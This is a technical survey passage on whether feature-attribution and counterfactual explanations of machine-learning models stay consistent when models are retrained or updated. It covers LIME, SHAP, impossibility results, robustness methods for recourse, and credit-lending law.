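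Explanations helped less when they came from a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. So agreement on one answer is weak evidence that two models would answer similar questions for the same reasons. Liu and colleagues' proxies have an advantage here because their first check also tests behaviour on altered inputs.

Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations became more informative with each step up in size among the six Qwen 3 models and tended to do so among the Gemma 3 models, but they found no clear trend among proprietary models. They suggest that size helps only up to a modest level of ability. These results concern how much an explanation reveals about one model, and a more informative explanation could still change completely with the next version.

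### Models that change behind an API

Researchers can query many of the largest models only through the provider's API, and the provider can replace a model without changing its name. If a researcher explains the same prompt in March and in June and gets different results, they may misjudge whether the difference came from a new model or from sampling noise.

A model update can also happen while LIME is computing an explanation. Suppose LIME sends its altered copies in random order, and the new model processes the last 40%. Because LIME's scores are linear in the outputs when the fit is fixed, the expected scores are 60% of the old model's plus 40% of the new one's. If the two models' scores for two words are (0.40, 0.30) and (0.20, 0.40), the expected scores are about (0.32, 0.34), which describe neither model. Stored outputs can cause the same problem over a longer period. If the model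 is updated between March and June, a program that reuses March outputs to save queries in June combines two models in one explanation.

A researcher can check for model updates by sending a fixed set of control prompts before and after each explanation. Because the model's answers vary randomly, one changed reply doesn't show that the model was updated, so each control prompt must be repeated many times. If a model approves a test application 90 times out of 100 before the explanation and 70 times out of 100 afterwards, the difference is more than three and a half times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. Control prompts can still miss an update that affects only other inputs. When two models are available at the same time, sending each altered copy of the input to both in turn at least prevents a difference in dates from being mistaken for a difference between models.

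Updates to the target model can also make a proxy unreliable. Liu and colleagues compare the proxy's explanations with the target's only once for each task. If the provider then replaces the target, the new model may give the same answers to ordinary prompts, and so pass the check on each input, but respond differently when words are missing. The proxy's explanations would remain consistent, because the proxy has not changed, but they would describe a model no longer in use.

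## Does an inconsistent explanation mean a wrong one?

An inconsistent explanation isn't necessarily wrong. If two networks depend on different features, accurate explanations of them should differ. But an explanation can also change for reasons unrelated to how the model treats the person whose result is being explained, and it can stay the same for two models that behave in opposite ways. Whether an explanation is faithful to the model therefore has to be tested separately, which is difficult because nobody has a list of the true reasons for a deep network's outputs to check it against.

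### Two readings of a changed explanation

One view is that people shouldn't trust a method whose answers change when nothing important seems to have changed. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, reviewed LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad and concluded that adopting them may be worse than not using them. Small changes to an input can alter the explanation, developers can manipulate it, and people tend to believe explanations even when they are random. Galinkin ran no new experiments and wasn't writing about retraining, but the argument applies there too, since a doctor who reads an explanation that looks certain gets no warning that a retrained network may produce a different one.

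Inconsistent explanations do mean that at least one is wrong when the inconsistency comes from sampling noise. If two KernelSHAP runs on one unchanged network rank different features first, at least one run has ranked the wrong feature first, unless the two features tie for the highest exact Shapley value.

The other interpretation is that the explanations changed because the networks did, so the inconsistency comes from the training, or from data that many different models fit equally well. This must be true for exact Shapley values with a fixed background, because they depend only on the model's outputs.

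Preparing the data differently can have the same effect as changing the model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and sorted the values of one continuous feature into bins. The predicted class changed in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but in 45% to 94% of cases the SHAP values changed a lot while the class stayed the same. KernelSHAP was in effect explaining the same model at a slightly different input and against a different background. The ranking of features over the whole dataset barely changed.

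### Do weak correlations put the blame on the models?

Watson and colleagues defend the second reading. Having found low consistency among retrained networks, they checked whether poor explanations could be the cause, using three measures of quality. One, explanation accuracy, is how well a model trained on the explanations alone performs the original task. They correlated the other two, infidelity and sensitivity, with consistency. For an attribution $\phi$ of model $f$ at input $x$, and a random change $I$ to the input, infidelity equals

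$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - (f(x) - f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Infidelity is the attribution's average squared error in predicting how far the output will fall when $I$ is subtracted from the input. Sensitivity is how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Lower values are better for both.

Across architectures, consistency had a correlation of 0.4 with infidelity and −0.3 with sensitivity. Watson and colleagues called both correlations weak and concluded that quality measures can't detect inconsistency. They also concluded that if the explanations are faithful, the inconsistency must come from the trained models.

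The second conclusion depends on that condition, which the correlations don't establish. The correlation could be just as weak if the explanations were badly unfaithful for every architecture. The sign is also a problem, because infidelity measures error, so a correlation of 0.4 means that the more consistent architectures tended to have less faithful explanations.

The correlations are also very uncertain because Watson and colleagues report SHAP consistency for only nine combinations of architecture and dataset. The 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8 for the first correlation and from −0.8 to 0.5 for the second. Infidelity also depends on scale. Doubling a model's outputs and attributions quadruples it, so differences in infidelity between digit classifiers and X-ray classifiers may partly reflect the size of their outputs.

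Watson and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients was also inconsistent, scoring 0.17 for DenseNet-121 against 0.33 for SHAP. The two methods work very differently, so they are less likely to share a fault, and this result supports the second reading better than the correlations do. Watson and colleagues also compared the layers of small networks trained with different seeds, and found that the final layers were similar but the convolutional layers were not. That comparison is weak evidence about model-agnostic explanations, which don't use the layers.

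### Consistency at the expense of faithfulness

A method can be consistent because it hardly depends on the model. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some explanation methods produce similar outputs even after the model's parameters or labels change. Such a method would score very well on a retraining test.

Even a sound method may have to sacrifice either consistency or fidelity. For the lender's two identical income features, conditional SHAP gives (½, ½) for both models, while independent replacement gives (1, 0) for model A, which outputs $x_1$. If the infidelity test lowers one feature at a time by 1, the consistent explanation, (½, ½), predicts that model A's output will fall by ½ each time. The actual falls are 1 and 0, so that explanation's infidelity is ¼, while (1, 0) has an infidelity of 0. If the test instead lowers both features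 together, as happens with real applicants, both explanations predict the fall correctly and have an infidelity of 0.

The answer therefore depends on whether a network's behavior on unrealistic inputs matters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if training has covered the kind of altered input the attribution uses. Methods that fill in missing features with values outside the training data fail this condition. By that standard, differences between two networks that appear only on such inputs don't matter.

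Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if good models rank correlated features in opposite orders. "Stable" means that one ranking serves all the models, and "complete" means that it has no ties. Their argument is that if one model relies more on income and another more on debts, a faithful ranking must put income first for one and debts first for the other, so no single ranking can be faithful to both. They checked the proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

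Caraker and colleagues propose using ties to avoid inconsistency. But they define a faithful ranking as one that places income above debts whenever the model relies more on income, so a tie is unfaithful too. Ties help only under a weaker definition that just forbids reversing the model's order. When good models really disagree, strictly faithful rankings will have some inconsistency.

### Different methods, one model

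Another way to look for errors is to explain one model with several methods, as Krishna and colleagues did in 2022 with LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. On news items, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words, and the average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.11 for KernelSHAP and 0.27 for LIME. Sampling noise may have contributed, since Müller and colleagues found KernelSHAP very noisy on similar news items even with 300 samples.

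LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better on photographs classified by a ResNet-18, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a top-feature overlap of 0.95. But the regions they scored came from maps that outline whole objects, so there were probably few to rank.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may increase with model complexity, because disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression. They reason that a more complex model is harder to approximate, so different methods are more likely to make different errors.

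Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model outputs $2x_1 + x_2$ and the input is $(1, 3)$. A plain gradient gives (2, 1), which is how much the output rises per unit of each feature. Gradient times Input gives (2, 3), which is how much each feature adds to the output of 5. The two methods rank the features in opposite order, but both are correct because they measure different things. This fits the pattern Krishna and colleagues found on tabular data, where plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed.

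They then asked 25 researchers and data scientists which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. About a third of the reasons given concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky in an audit, because the most important faults may be ones nobody expected.

Measures of faithfulness don't settle such conflicts either. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that any two of three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The measures are infidelity, comprehensiveness (how far the output falls without the selected words) and sufficiency (how far it falls when only the selected words remain). Imagine a classifier that reads the review "superb, not bad":

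| Words the classifier sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| superb, not, bad | 0.9 |
| superb | 0.9 |
| not, bad | 0.9 |
| superb, bad | 0.5 |
| not | 0.5 |

One explanation selects "superb" and another selects "not". "Superb" scores better on sufficiency because it alone keeps the probability at 0.9, while "not" alone gives 0.5. "Not" scores better on comprehensiveness because deleting it lowers the probability to 0.5, while deleting "superb" changes nothing.

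*DeepFaith* (2025) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. On one task with medical scans, a plain gradient method had an infidelity of 0.004, while KernelSHAP's was 0.038, almost ten times as high. But across ten measures of faithfulness, KernelSHAP had the better average rank, 4.2 against 13.2 for the gradient method. Watson and colleagues might have found a different result with another measure.

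### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can learn from an attribution how the model would respond to a change in one feature. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and an auditor whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in the X-ray.

Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. "Complete" here means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on baseline data. "Linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem makes two assumptions:

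- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and some baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of models can combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Reasonably complex ReLU networks can do this.

Under these assumptions, no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. If a rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model whose predictions rise with income, it is right at most 20% of the time for some models whose predictions fall with income.

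For example, suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness then fixes the feature's score at $f(1) - f(0)$, regardless of the model's outputs between 0 and 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $3x$ up to ½, then $2 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| $3x - 1$ up to ½, then $x$ | −1 | 1 | 2 | Output rises |

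The first two models have the same score, although a small increase helps in one and hurts in the other. The first and third are identical for every value above ½ but have different scores. So a retrained network can get a different SHAP explanation just because its output for the baseline has changed. If it still treats small changes to this applicant's data exactly as before, the inconsistency doesn't affect the applicant's question.

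The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every test.

One of the two tests was unfair to SHAP. It assumed a high score meant that raising the feature would raise the output. But in a linear model, SHAP's score is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, so a feature that raises the output gets a negative score when its value is below average. The other test avoids this problem because it used only the size of the score to find features that affect the output, but SHAP mostly did poorly there too.

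Several approaches fall outside the theorem. In a linear model, a user who knows the baseline can recover the coefficients. Gradients correctly describe sufficiently small changes. The theorem doesn't cover LIME because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, LIME's weights don't satisfy the Shapley axioms. A version of LIME that sampled close to the input did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but no better than guessing on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions and shows that scoring groups of features together avoids it.

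The most reliable escape is to query the model directly. If the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit, then $n$ random changes within a range $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and they never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five queries are enough for a 90% chance of detection. Ten features changed together need about 20,000.

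### Tests against known relations

Simulated data allow a different test, because the researcher knows what produced the outcome. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) were concerned about how business researchers use SHAP and LIME. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, they reviewed 181 papers and found that 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about the real world. The figure was 16.1% among papers in leading journals.

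They simulated 81 datasets with 10 to 30 features and explained the most accurate model for each, chosen from tree models, small neural networks and others. They measured how often the explanation gave the correct direction of a feature's effect, and how well its ranking of features correlated with the true ranking. Average scores were high, but the worst rank correlation for SHAP was about 0.5, which is still partly right, and the worst direction score for LIME was also about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

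These failures come mostly from the models. To get the "true" ranking, Wang and colleagues applied SHAP to the process that generated the data, so any fault in SHAP would largely cancel out. Some failures were also unavoidable, because in a third of the datasets one feature was an exact copy of another but could have a different effect on the outcome. No method could use the data to tell their effects apart.

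Disagreement between good models was a useful warning that an explanation might be wrong. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues compared ten models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. In a dataset with 20 features, one feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. The table shows how strongly two kinds of agreement correlated with recovering the truth.

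| Agreement between good models on | True ranking, SHAP | True ranking, LIME | True direction, SHAP | True direction, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Predictions | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

If good models rank the features similarly, the ranking is more likely to be true of the world, but agreement is much weaker evidence about direction. Averaging the ten models' explanations didn't remove the worst cases. Wang and colleagues report in their main text that averaging improved SHAP's directions, but in their appendix they report that it made them worse.

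*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) ran a more recent test on a language model, comparing SHAP scores for 116 of the model's internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. The correlation between the sizes of the scores and the effects was 0.26 with a linear model and 0.28 with a small neural network. SHAP showed no significant ability to identify the direction of the effects, although the linear model's own weights had a correlation of 0.41. This wasn't a model-agnostic use of SHAP, since the features lie inside the network, but it shows that SHAP can identify important features slightly better than chance and still fail to identify the direction of their effects.

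### What each purpose requires

Someone auditing one deployed model needs an explanation that is faithful to that model, even if a retrained copy would get a different one. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* suggests using post hoc explanations to generate claims, then testing them on the model. If an explanation ranks sex as important to a loan decision, the auditor can change the applicant's recorded sex and see whether the decision changes. If the edit produces an impossible case, the result should count as inconclusive.

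Scientists who want to learn about the world need explanations to agree across good models, because a faithful explanation of one model may describe only one of many ways to fit the data. But agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are right about the world. The two VGG networks in Re Depaolini and Hasson's study had the most similar maps, yet both seem to have tracked image quality instead of authenticity. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and testing them by other means, such as experiments.

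Reasons given to a person may need to be both consistent and faithful to the model. American lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant their principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the rules require those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. They examined a bank's proposal to choose the reasons using Shapley values, and found that the legal setting justifies some of the choices this method requires but leaves others open. A notice can be faithful to the model that made the decision even if a retrained model would have led to a different notice.

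That may not be enough for an applicant who wants to act on the reasons. Caraker and colleagues describe a lender whose model uses two closely correlated factors, income and debt-to-income ratio. After retraining, SHAP may name income as the main factor about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. The lender could always list both so that the notice would stay the same after retraining, but it would be wrong about any model that uses only one of them.

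## Do counterfactual explanations stay valid when the model is replaced?

Counterfactual explanations often become invalid when the model is replaced. In tests on small neural networks, a third to three quarters of the counterfactuals found by ordinary search methods commonly failed after retraining. Newer methods can make failures rare, but the person seeking a different outcome usually has to make a larger change.

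A counterfactual is valid for a model if the model gives the desired decision at that point, and it survives a replacement if the new model gives that decision too. The two models don't have to produce the same explanation. If the old model's counterfactual has a higher income and the new model's has lower debts, an applicant who raised their income is no worse off as long as the new model approves them.

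### Why the advice lands next to the boundary

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, write the usual search as

$$\min_{x'}\; \ell(f(x'), 1) + \lambda\, c(x, x').$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when the model's output at $x'$ is far from approval, $c$ measures the effort of getting from $x$ to $x'$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between $\ell$ and $c$. Many programs solve this with the network's gradients, but others need only its outputs, such as the growing-spheres method, which tries random points at increasing distances from the applicant until the model approves one. Both kinds of search favour the nearest approved point, which lies just past the decision boundary.

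Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 50. An applicant with a score of 45 asks what to change, and the lender tells them to reach 50.5. By the time they do, retraining has raised the threshold to 52, and the lender refuses them again. The new threshold changes the decision only for scores from 50 up to 52. That range may include only a small share of all applicants, but it includes everyone who followed the advice to reach 50.5.

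A safety margin would have helped. If the new threshold follows a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 2, the risk depends on the advice as follows:

| Recommended score | Change from 45 | Chance of refusal after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 52 | 7 | 16% |
| 53.3 | 8.3 | 5% |
| 54.7 | 9.7 | 1% |

*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) derives a formula for the share of counterfactuals that fail when a linear model's boundary moves away from the applicants by a distance $\delta$. If the search has the same chance of stopping at each step past the old boundary, that share is $1 - e^{-\rho\delta}$, where $1/\rho$ is the average overshoot. If the average overshoot is half a point and the boundary moves 2 points, 98% of the counterfactuals fail.

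### How often counterfactuals fail

An early study by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, used linear models and random forests on two credit datasets, but no neural networks. The researchers generated advice with one model and checked whether it still worked on others with similar error rates. Advice that would make applicants resemble real, creditworthy customers usually transferred better than advice to make the smallest possible changes, but it required larger changes.

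Rawal and colleagues retrained models on new data, using bail records from 1978 and 1980, school records from Jordan and Kuwait, and a credit dataset before and after its publishers corrected coding errors. Their smaller neural network had three hidden layers of at most 10 units, and the larger had five of at most 20. The table shows how many of the counterfactuals generated with Wachter and colleagues' search method failed.

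| Model | Bail | Schools | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 1% | 76% | 37% |
| Smaller neural network | 91% | 50% | No counterfactuals found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

High accuracy did not keep counterfactuals valid, since all four bail models were at least 94% accurate before and after the update. Using a simple model did not guarantee validity either. Logistic regression reaches the same solution whatever the random seed, but new data can still move its decision boundary. The larger network did better than the smaller one, but two sizes are too few to show an effect of size.

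Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, tested much smaller changes to training. For each dataset they trained a base network with one to three hidden layers of at most 128 units, then 100 more networks with new random seeds. They trained another 100 with the original starting weights but one training example removed. These are the failure rates for counterfactuals that minimise Euclidean distance, which they found using gradients:

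| Dataset | One example removed | New seed |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 36% | 56% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 27% | 72% |
| HELOC (credit) | 55% | 61% |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | 64% | 77% |
| CTG (fetal heart recordings) | 48% | 49% |
| Warfarin (drug doses) | 35% | 30% |

If retraining were equally likely to move the boundary in either direction, about half of the points on it would fail. Several of these rates are well above half, probably because the search looks for the nearest approved point and so tends to pick points that this particular network approves but another is less likely to. Black and colleagues note that the search is mathematically the same as looking for adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that cause a network to misclassify it.

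*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) is the most systematic comparison so far. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five base networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, on each of four tabular datasets. They then built 200 changed versions of each network, using new seeds, resampled or relabelled data, different widths and depths, and small random shifts of the weights, among other changes. Averaged over the changes, between 32% and 48% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method were no longer valid, depending on the dataset.

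The networks' predictions on ordinary test cases changed far less. A new seed altered 4.6% of them, and a new architecture altered 4.7%. An auditor who sees that a new model agrees with the old one on 95% of applicants therefore can't conclude that 95% of past advice still works. Among networks this small, changing the width or depth also seems to alter predictions about as much as changing the seed does.

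### Is a longer change always safer?

Rawal and colleagues argued that counterfactuals that make smaller changes to the input are more likely to become invalid when the model is replaced, because they tend to lie closer to the decision boundary. That holds for a linear model, which has a single boundary. Black and colleagues proved that it need not hold even for a network with one hidden layer, since moving a point away from one boundary may bring it closer to another.

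Suppose a network approves scores from 50 to 60, refuses those between 60 and 65, and approves everything above. For an applicant just below 50, reaching 59 takes a much larger change than reaching 52, but 59 is only one point from a boundary. If retraining lowers the upper limit from 60 to 58, a score of 59 is refused, while 52 is still approved. In Black and colleagues' experiments, the size of the recommended change explained between 1% and 17% of the variation in counterfactuals' failure rates.

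Their own method, Stable Neighbor Search, starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks nearby for a point where the network is confident and its output doesn't change abruptly. When the network was retrained with new random seeds, this reduced failures from 72% to 4% on Taiwanese Credit and from 61% to zero on HELOC. The average distance from the original input rose from 2.65 to 4.68 on Taiwanese Credit and from 0.11 to 1.71 on HELOC. So a stable counterfactual usually has to be farther from the input than the minimum, but moving it farther in an arbitrary direction may not help.

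### Optimising against a range of models

Upadhyay and colleagues proposed ROAR, which looks for advice that works even for the least favourable model within a chosen range:

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \ell(f_{w+\delta}(x'), 1) + \lambda\, c(x, x').$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights and $\Delta$ for the set of changes $\delta$ that the developer wants to guard against. In the one-feature example, if the threshold could be anywhere from 48 to 52, the advice would be to reach at least 52.

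ROAR works on linear models, so for a neural network it first fits a LIME model around the applicant and then varies that model's coefficients. Upadhyay and colleagues retrained a three-layer network on changed data and compared ROAR with Wachter and colleagues' method. They measured the size of each counterfactual change as the sum of the changes to all features.

| Data | Ordinary search: still valid | Ordinary search: cost | ROAR: still valid | ROAR: cost |
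|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, corrected | 47% | 0.55 | 72% | 1.83 |
| Small-business loans, later years | 52% | 3.78 | 97% | 4.90 |
| Students, another school | 48% | 10.09 | 97% | 21.05 |

On German Credit, 78% of ROAR's recommendations worked on the original network, compared with all of the ordinary ones. A recommendation that works on every model near the LIME fit can still fail if that fit misrepresents the network.

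### Probabilistic guarantees

Two networks can have very different weights and still make nearly the same predictions, so a range of weights is an awkward way to describe retraining. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, instead assume that the new network's output equals the old one's on average at every point and varies little on realistic data. They score a counterfactual $x$ by querying the old network $m$ at $k$ random neighbours $x_i$:

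$$R = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(m(x_i) - \gamma\lVert x - x_i\rVert\bigr),$$

where $\gamma$ is the fastest rate at which any new network's output can change. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the new network's output at $x$ is at least $R - \varepsilon$:

$$1 - \exp\left(\frac{-k\varepsilon^2}{8(\gamma+\gamma_m)^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\gamma_m$ is the corresponding rate for the old network and $\sigma$ is the spread of the neighbours. With 1,000 neighbours, $\sigma = 0.1$, both rates equal to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 99.96%.

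The guarantee is limited because the theorem also assumes that the average outputs of the two networks around $x$ differ by less than $\varepsilon/2$, or 0.025 in this example. The remaining uncertainty comes from the random choice of neighbours, so using more neighbours reduces it but doesn't make a future network more predictable. Developers rarely know $\gamma$, so in practice Hamman and colleagues replace $\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert$ with the observed difference $|m(x)-m(x_i)|$. That version needs only the network's outputs, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

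In experiments with 50 networks retrained from new starting weights, the method still raised the share of minimum-distance counterfactuals that stayed valid from 13.5% to 98.5% on HELOC and from 26.6% to 99.2% on German Credit. The counterfactuals' distance from the original input increased about two and a half times on both datasets.

No such method can protect against a developer who wants old advice to fail. Hamman and colleagues point out that someone can always build a model that matches the old one almost everywhere but returns a refusal at the recommended point. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) also offers only a conditional guarantee, which depends on the size of the model change.

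### Recommendations that several models accept

A developer who can train several good models can look for a change to the input that gets the desired outcome from all of them. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) does this with a fixed limit on the size of the change. The algorithm repeatedly finds the best change for a weighted mix of the models, then gives more weight to the models that score the result lowest. The models can be of different types.

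An applicant may need a larger change to satisfy several models at once than to satisfy each one separately. With 24 linear models of German Credit and a budget of 2, a refused applicant could satisfy 92.5% of the models on average, taking each model alone. Only 64.4% of applicants could satisfy every model with a separate change for each, and 57.2% could do so with one common change. With a budget of 5, Jabbari's algorithm found a common change for 99.7% of applicants.

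Counterfactual explanations that work on known models may fail on new ones. Jabbari searched for changes that would produce the desired prediction from 12 networks, each with one hidden layer of 20 units, then tested the changes on 50 further networks. On COMPAS, 92% of the changes worked on all 12 known networks and 90% worked on all 50 new ones. On German Credit, 94% worked on all 12 known networks but only 20% worked on all 50 new ones. For a method that looked for the smallest change that would work on all 12, the share that worked on all 50 new networks fell to zero on both datasets, probably because its changes ended at the decision boundary of the strictest known network.

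Requiring all 50 networks to accept a change is a severe test, however. If each network independently had a 97% chance of accepting it, all 50 would do so only 22% of the time. A lender replaces its model with just one new model, so an applicant's chances could be much better than 20%.

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, avoid training a collection of models by approximating the Rashomon set with an ellipsoid around the trained weights $\hat\theta$. A linear model's advice $x$ then works for every model in the ellipsoid if

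$$\hat\theta^\top x - \sqrt{2\epsilon\, x^\top H^{-1}x} \ge t,$$

where $t$ is the approval threshold, $\epsilon$ the allowed extra loss and $H$ the curvature of the loss. The square root is a safety margin, which grows in directions where the training data constrain the weights less. For neural networks, the method varies only the last layer, so its guarantee doesn't cover retraining the whole network with a new seed. It also needs the weights, which makes it unsuitable for outsiders.

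*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proposes a less strict rule, in which the user sets the minimum average probability of approval across an ensemble. The average can be high even when one model gives a low probability. For example, if nine models give a probability of 0.9 and one gives 0.1, the average is 0.82.

### What the remedies cost

Kostrzewa and Zięba tested the remedies on the same changed networks. In the table, survival is the average over all eight kinds of network change, and distance is the average change per feature relative to that feature's usual spread.

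| Method | Access to the network | HELOC: survival | HELOC: distance | Breast Cancer: survival | Breast Cancer: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | Gradients | 52% | 0.44 | 68% | 1.16 |
| APΔS | Weights | 95% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.69 |
| ROAR with LIME | Outputs | 93% | 0.48 | 95% | 1.23 |
| BetaRCE | Outputs, plus 32 retrained networks | 98% | 0.92 | 97% | 1.86 |
| RNCE | Weights | 99% | 0.95 | 99% | 1.57 |
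| RobX, balanced | Outputs and training data | 100% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.92 |
| RobX, strict | Outputs and training data | 100% | 1.37 | 100% | 2.62 |

RobX moves a counterfactual towards a real, approved training case until the model's outputs around it are high and steady. Its counterfactuals stayed valid best after retraining, which shows that a method can protect against retraining without access to the model's weights. But on HELOC, even the balanced version of RobX required about twice as much change as the ordinary search. The strict version required still more, for almost no gain.

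The APΔS results show why robustness claims need to be specific about the kind of model change. The method's guarantee covers small random weight shifts, and 94% of its counterfactuals on the Breast Cancer dataset survived such shifts. Only 11% survived a new seed and 16% a new architecture. ROAR's survival figures exclude recommendations that failed on the original network, which made up 27% of its recommendations on Wine Quality, another of the four datasets.

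Success may also differ between groups. In Jabbari's tests with 24 linear models, doubling the budget shrank the gap in success between people under 40 and older people on Give Me Some Credit from 37 to 20 percentage points. On COMPAS, it widened the gap between women and men from 7 to 16.5 points, though many of these estimates are uncertain.

### Reasons, advice and the law

A counterfactual that fails after retraining may still have correctly explained the original decision. Under the original model, the applicant with 45 points would have got the loan with 50.5, so the explanation of the refusal was accurate even though it was unreliable as advice.

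In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, but not to explain how to obtain approval next time. If a lender retrains its model and refuses the same person again, it must give reasons for the new decision, and these can differ from the earlier ones.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring, significantly affects them. The explanation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this article applies from 2 August 2026. However, in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. This delay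 could postpone the right in practice.

Neither law requires explanations to stay the same across model versions or lenders to honour advice from an earlier model. Pawelczyk and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no legal framework for advice that becomes harder to follow after a model update. A lender could choose to honour its advice by giving it an expiry date and using the old model to judge anyone who follows it in time.

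## What makes explanations more consistent, and at what cost?

Sampling noise is the easiest source of inconsistency to reduce, because a user can query the model more often. Differences between trained networks are harder to reduce. Changes to training help somewhat, and averaging explanations across many networks should help more, but it requires training all of those networks. Other options are to report only the findings that hold across good models, or to replace the network with a model simple enough to interpret directly.

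### Sampling until the answer settles

Quadrupling the number of samples roughly halves the noise in LIME and KernelSHAP, but users still have to decide how many samples are enough. The sample sizes that theory guarantees to be sufficient are too large to be of much practical help. For LIME without a penalty on large coefficients, *What does LIME really see in images?* proves that explanations stabilize once the number of samples reaches a threshold that grows with the seventh power of the number of super-pixels. For 50 super-pixels, that power alone is about 780 billion. *GLIME* (2023) covers LIME with such a penalty, and its sufficient sample size grows at least 16-fold with every added feature. Both results are worst-case guarantees, and real explanations often stabilize with far fewer samples. Most of Müller and colleagues' text classifiers needed only 100.

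*S-LIME* (2021) sets the sample size while the explanation is running. It builds on a common version of LIME that selects features one at a time, each time adding the feature most strongly correlated with whatever the features already chosen fail to explain. When two candidates are nearly level, sampling noise decides between them, and the choice affects every later step. S-LIME therefore adds a statistical test:

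1. Draw $n$ altered copies, for example 1,000, and find the two strongest candidates.
2. Divide the gap between them by its standard error to get $z$. If $z$ is above a threshold such as 1.64, a new sample would probably favour the same feature, so add it and look for the next one.
3. Otherwise, increase the sample to about $n\,(1.64/z)^2$ copies and start again. If the gap is 0.8 standard errors with 1,000 copies, this gives about 4,200.
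4. Stop testing when the sample reaches a fixed maximum. Without one, two equally important features would keep the program running forever.

The table shows the average Jaccard similarity between the features selected in 20 repeated runs. The random forest classifies breast tumours from 30 features. The recurrent network, which has 32 internal units, predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours (600 features).

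| Features compared | Random forest: LIME | Random forest: S-LIME | Recurrent network: LIME | Recurrent network: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
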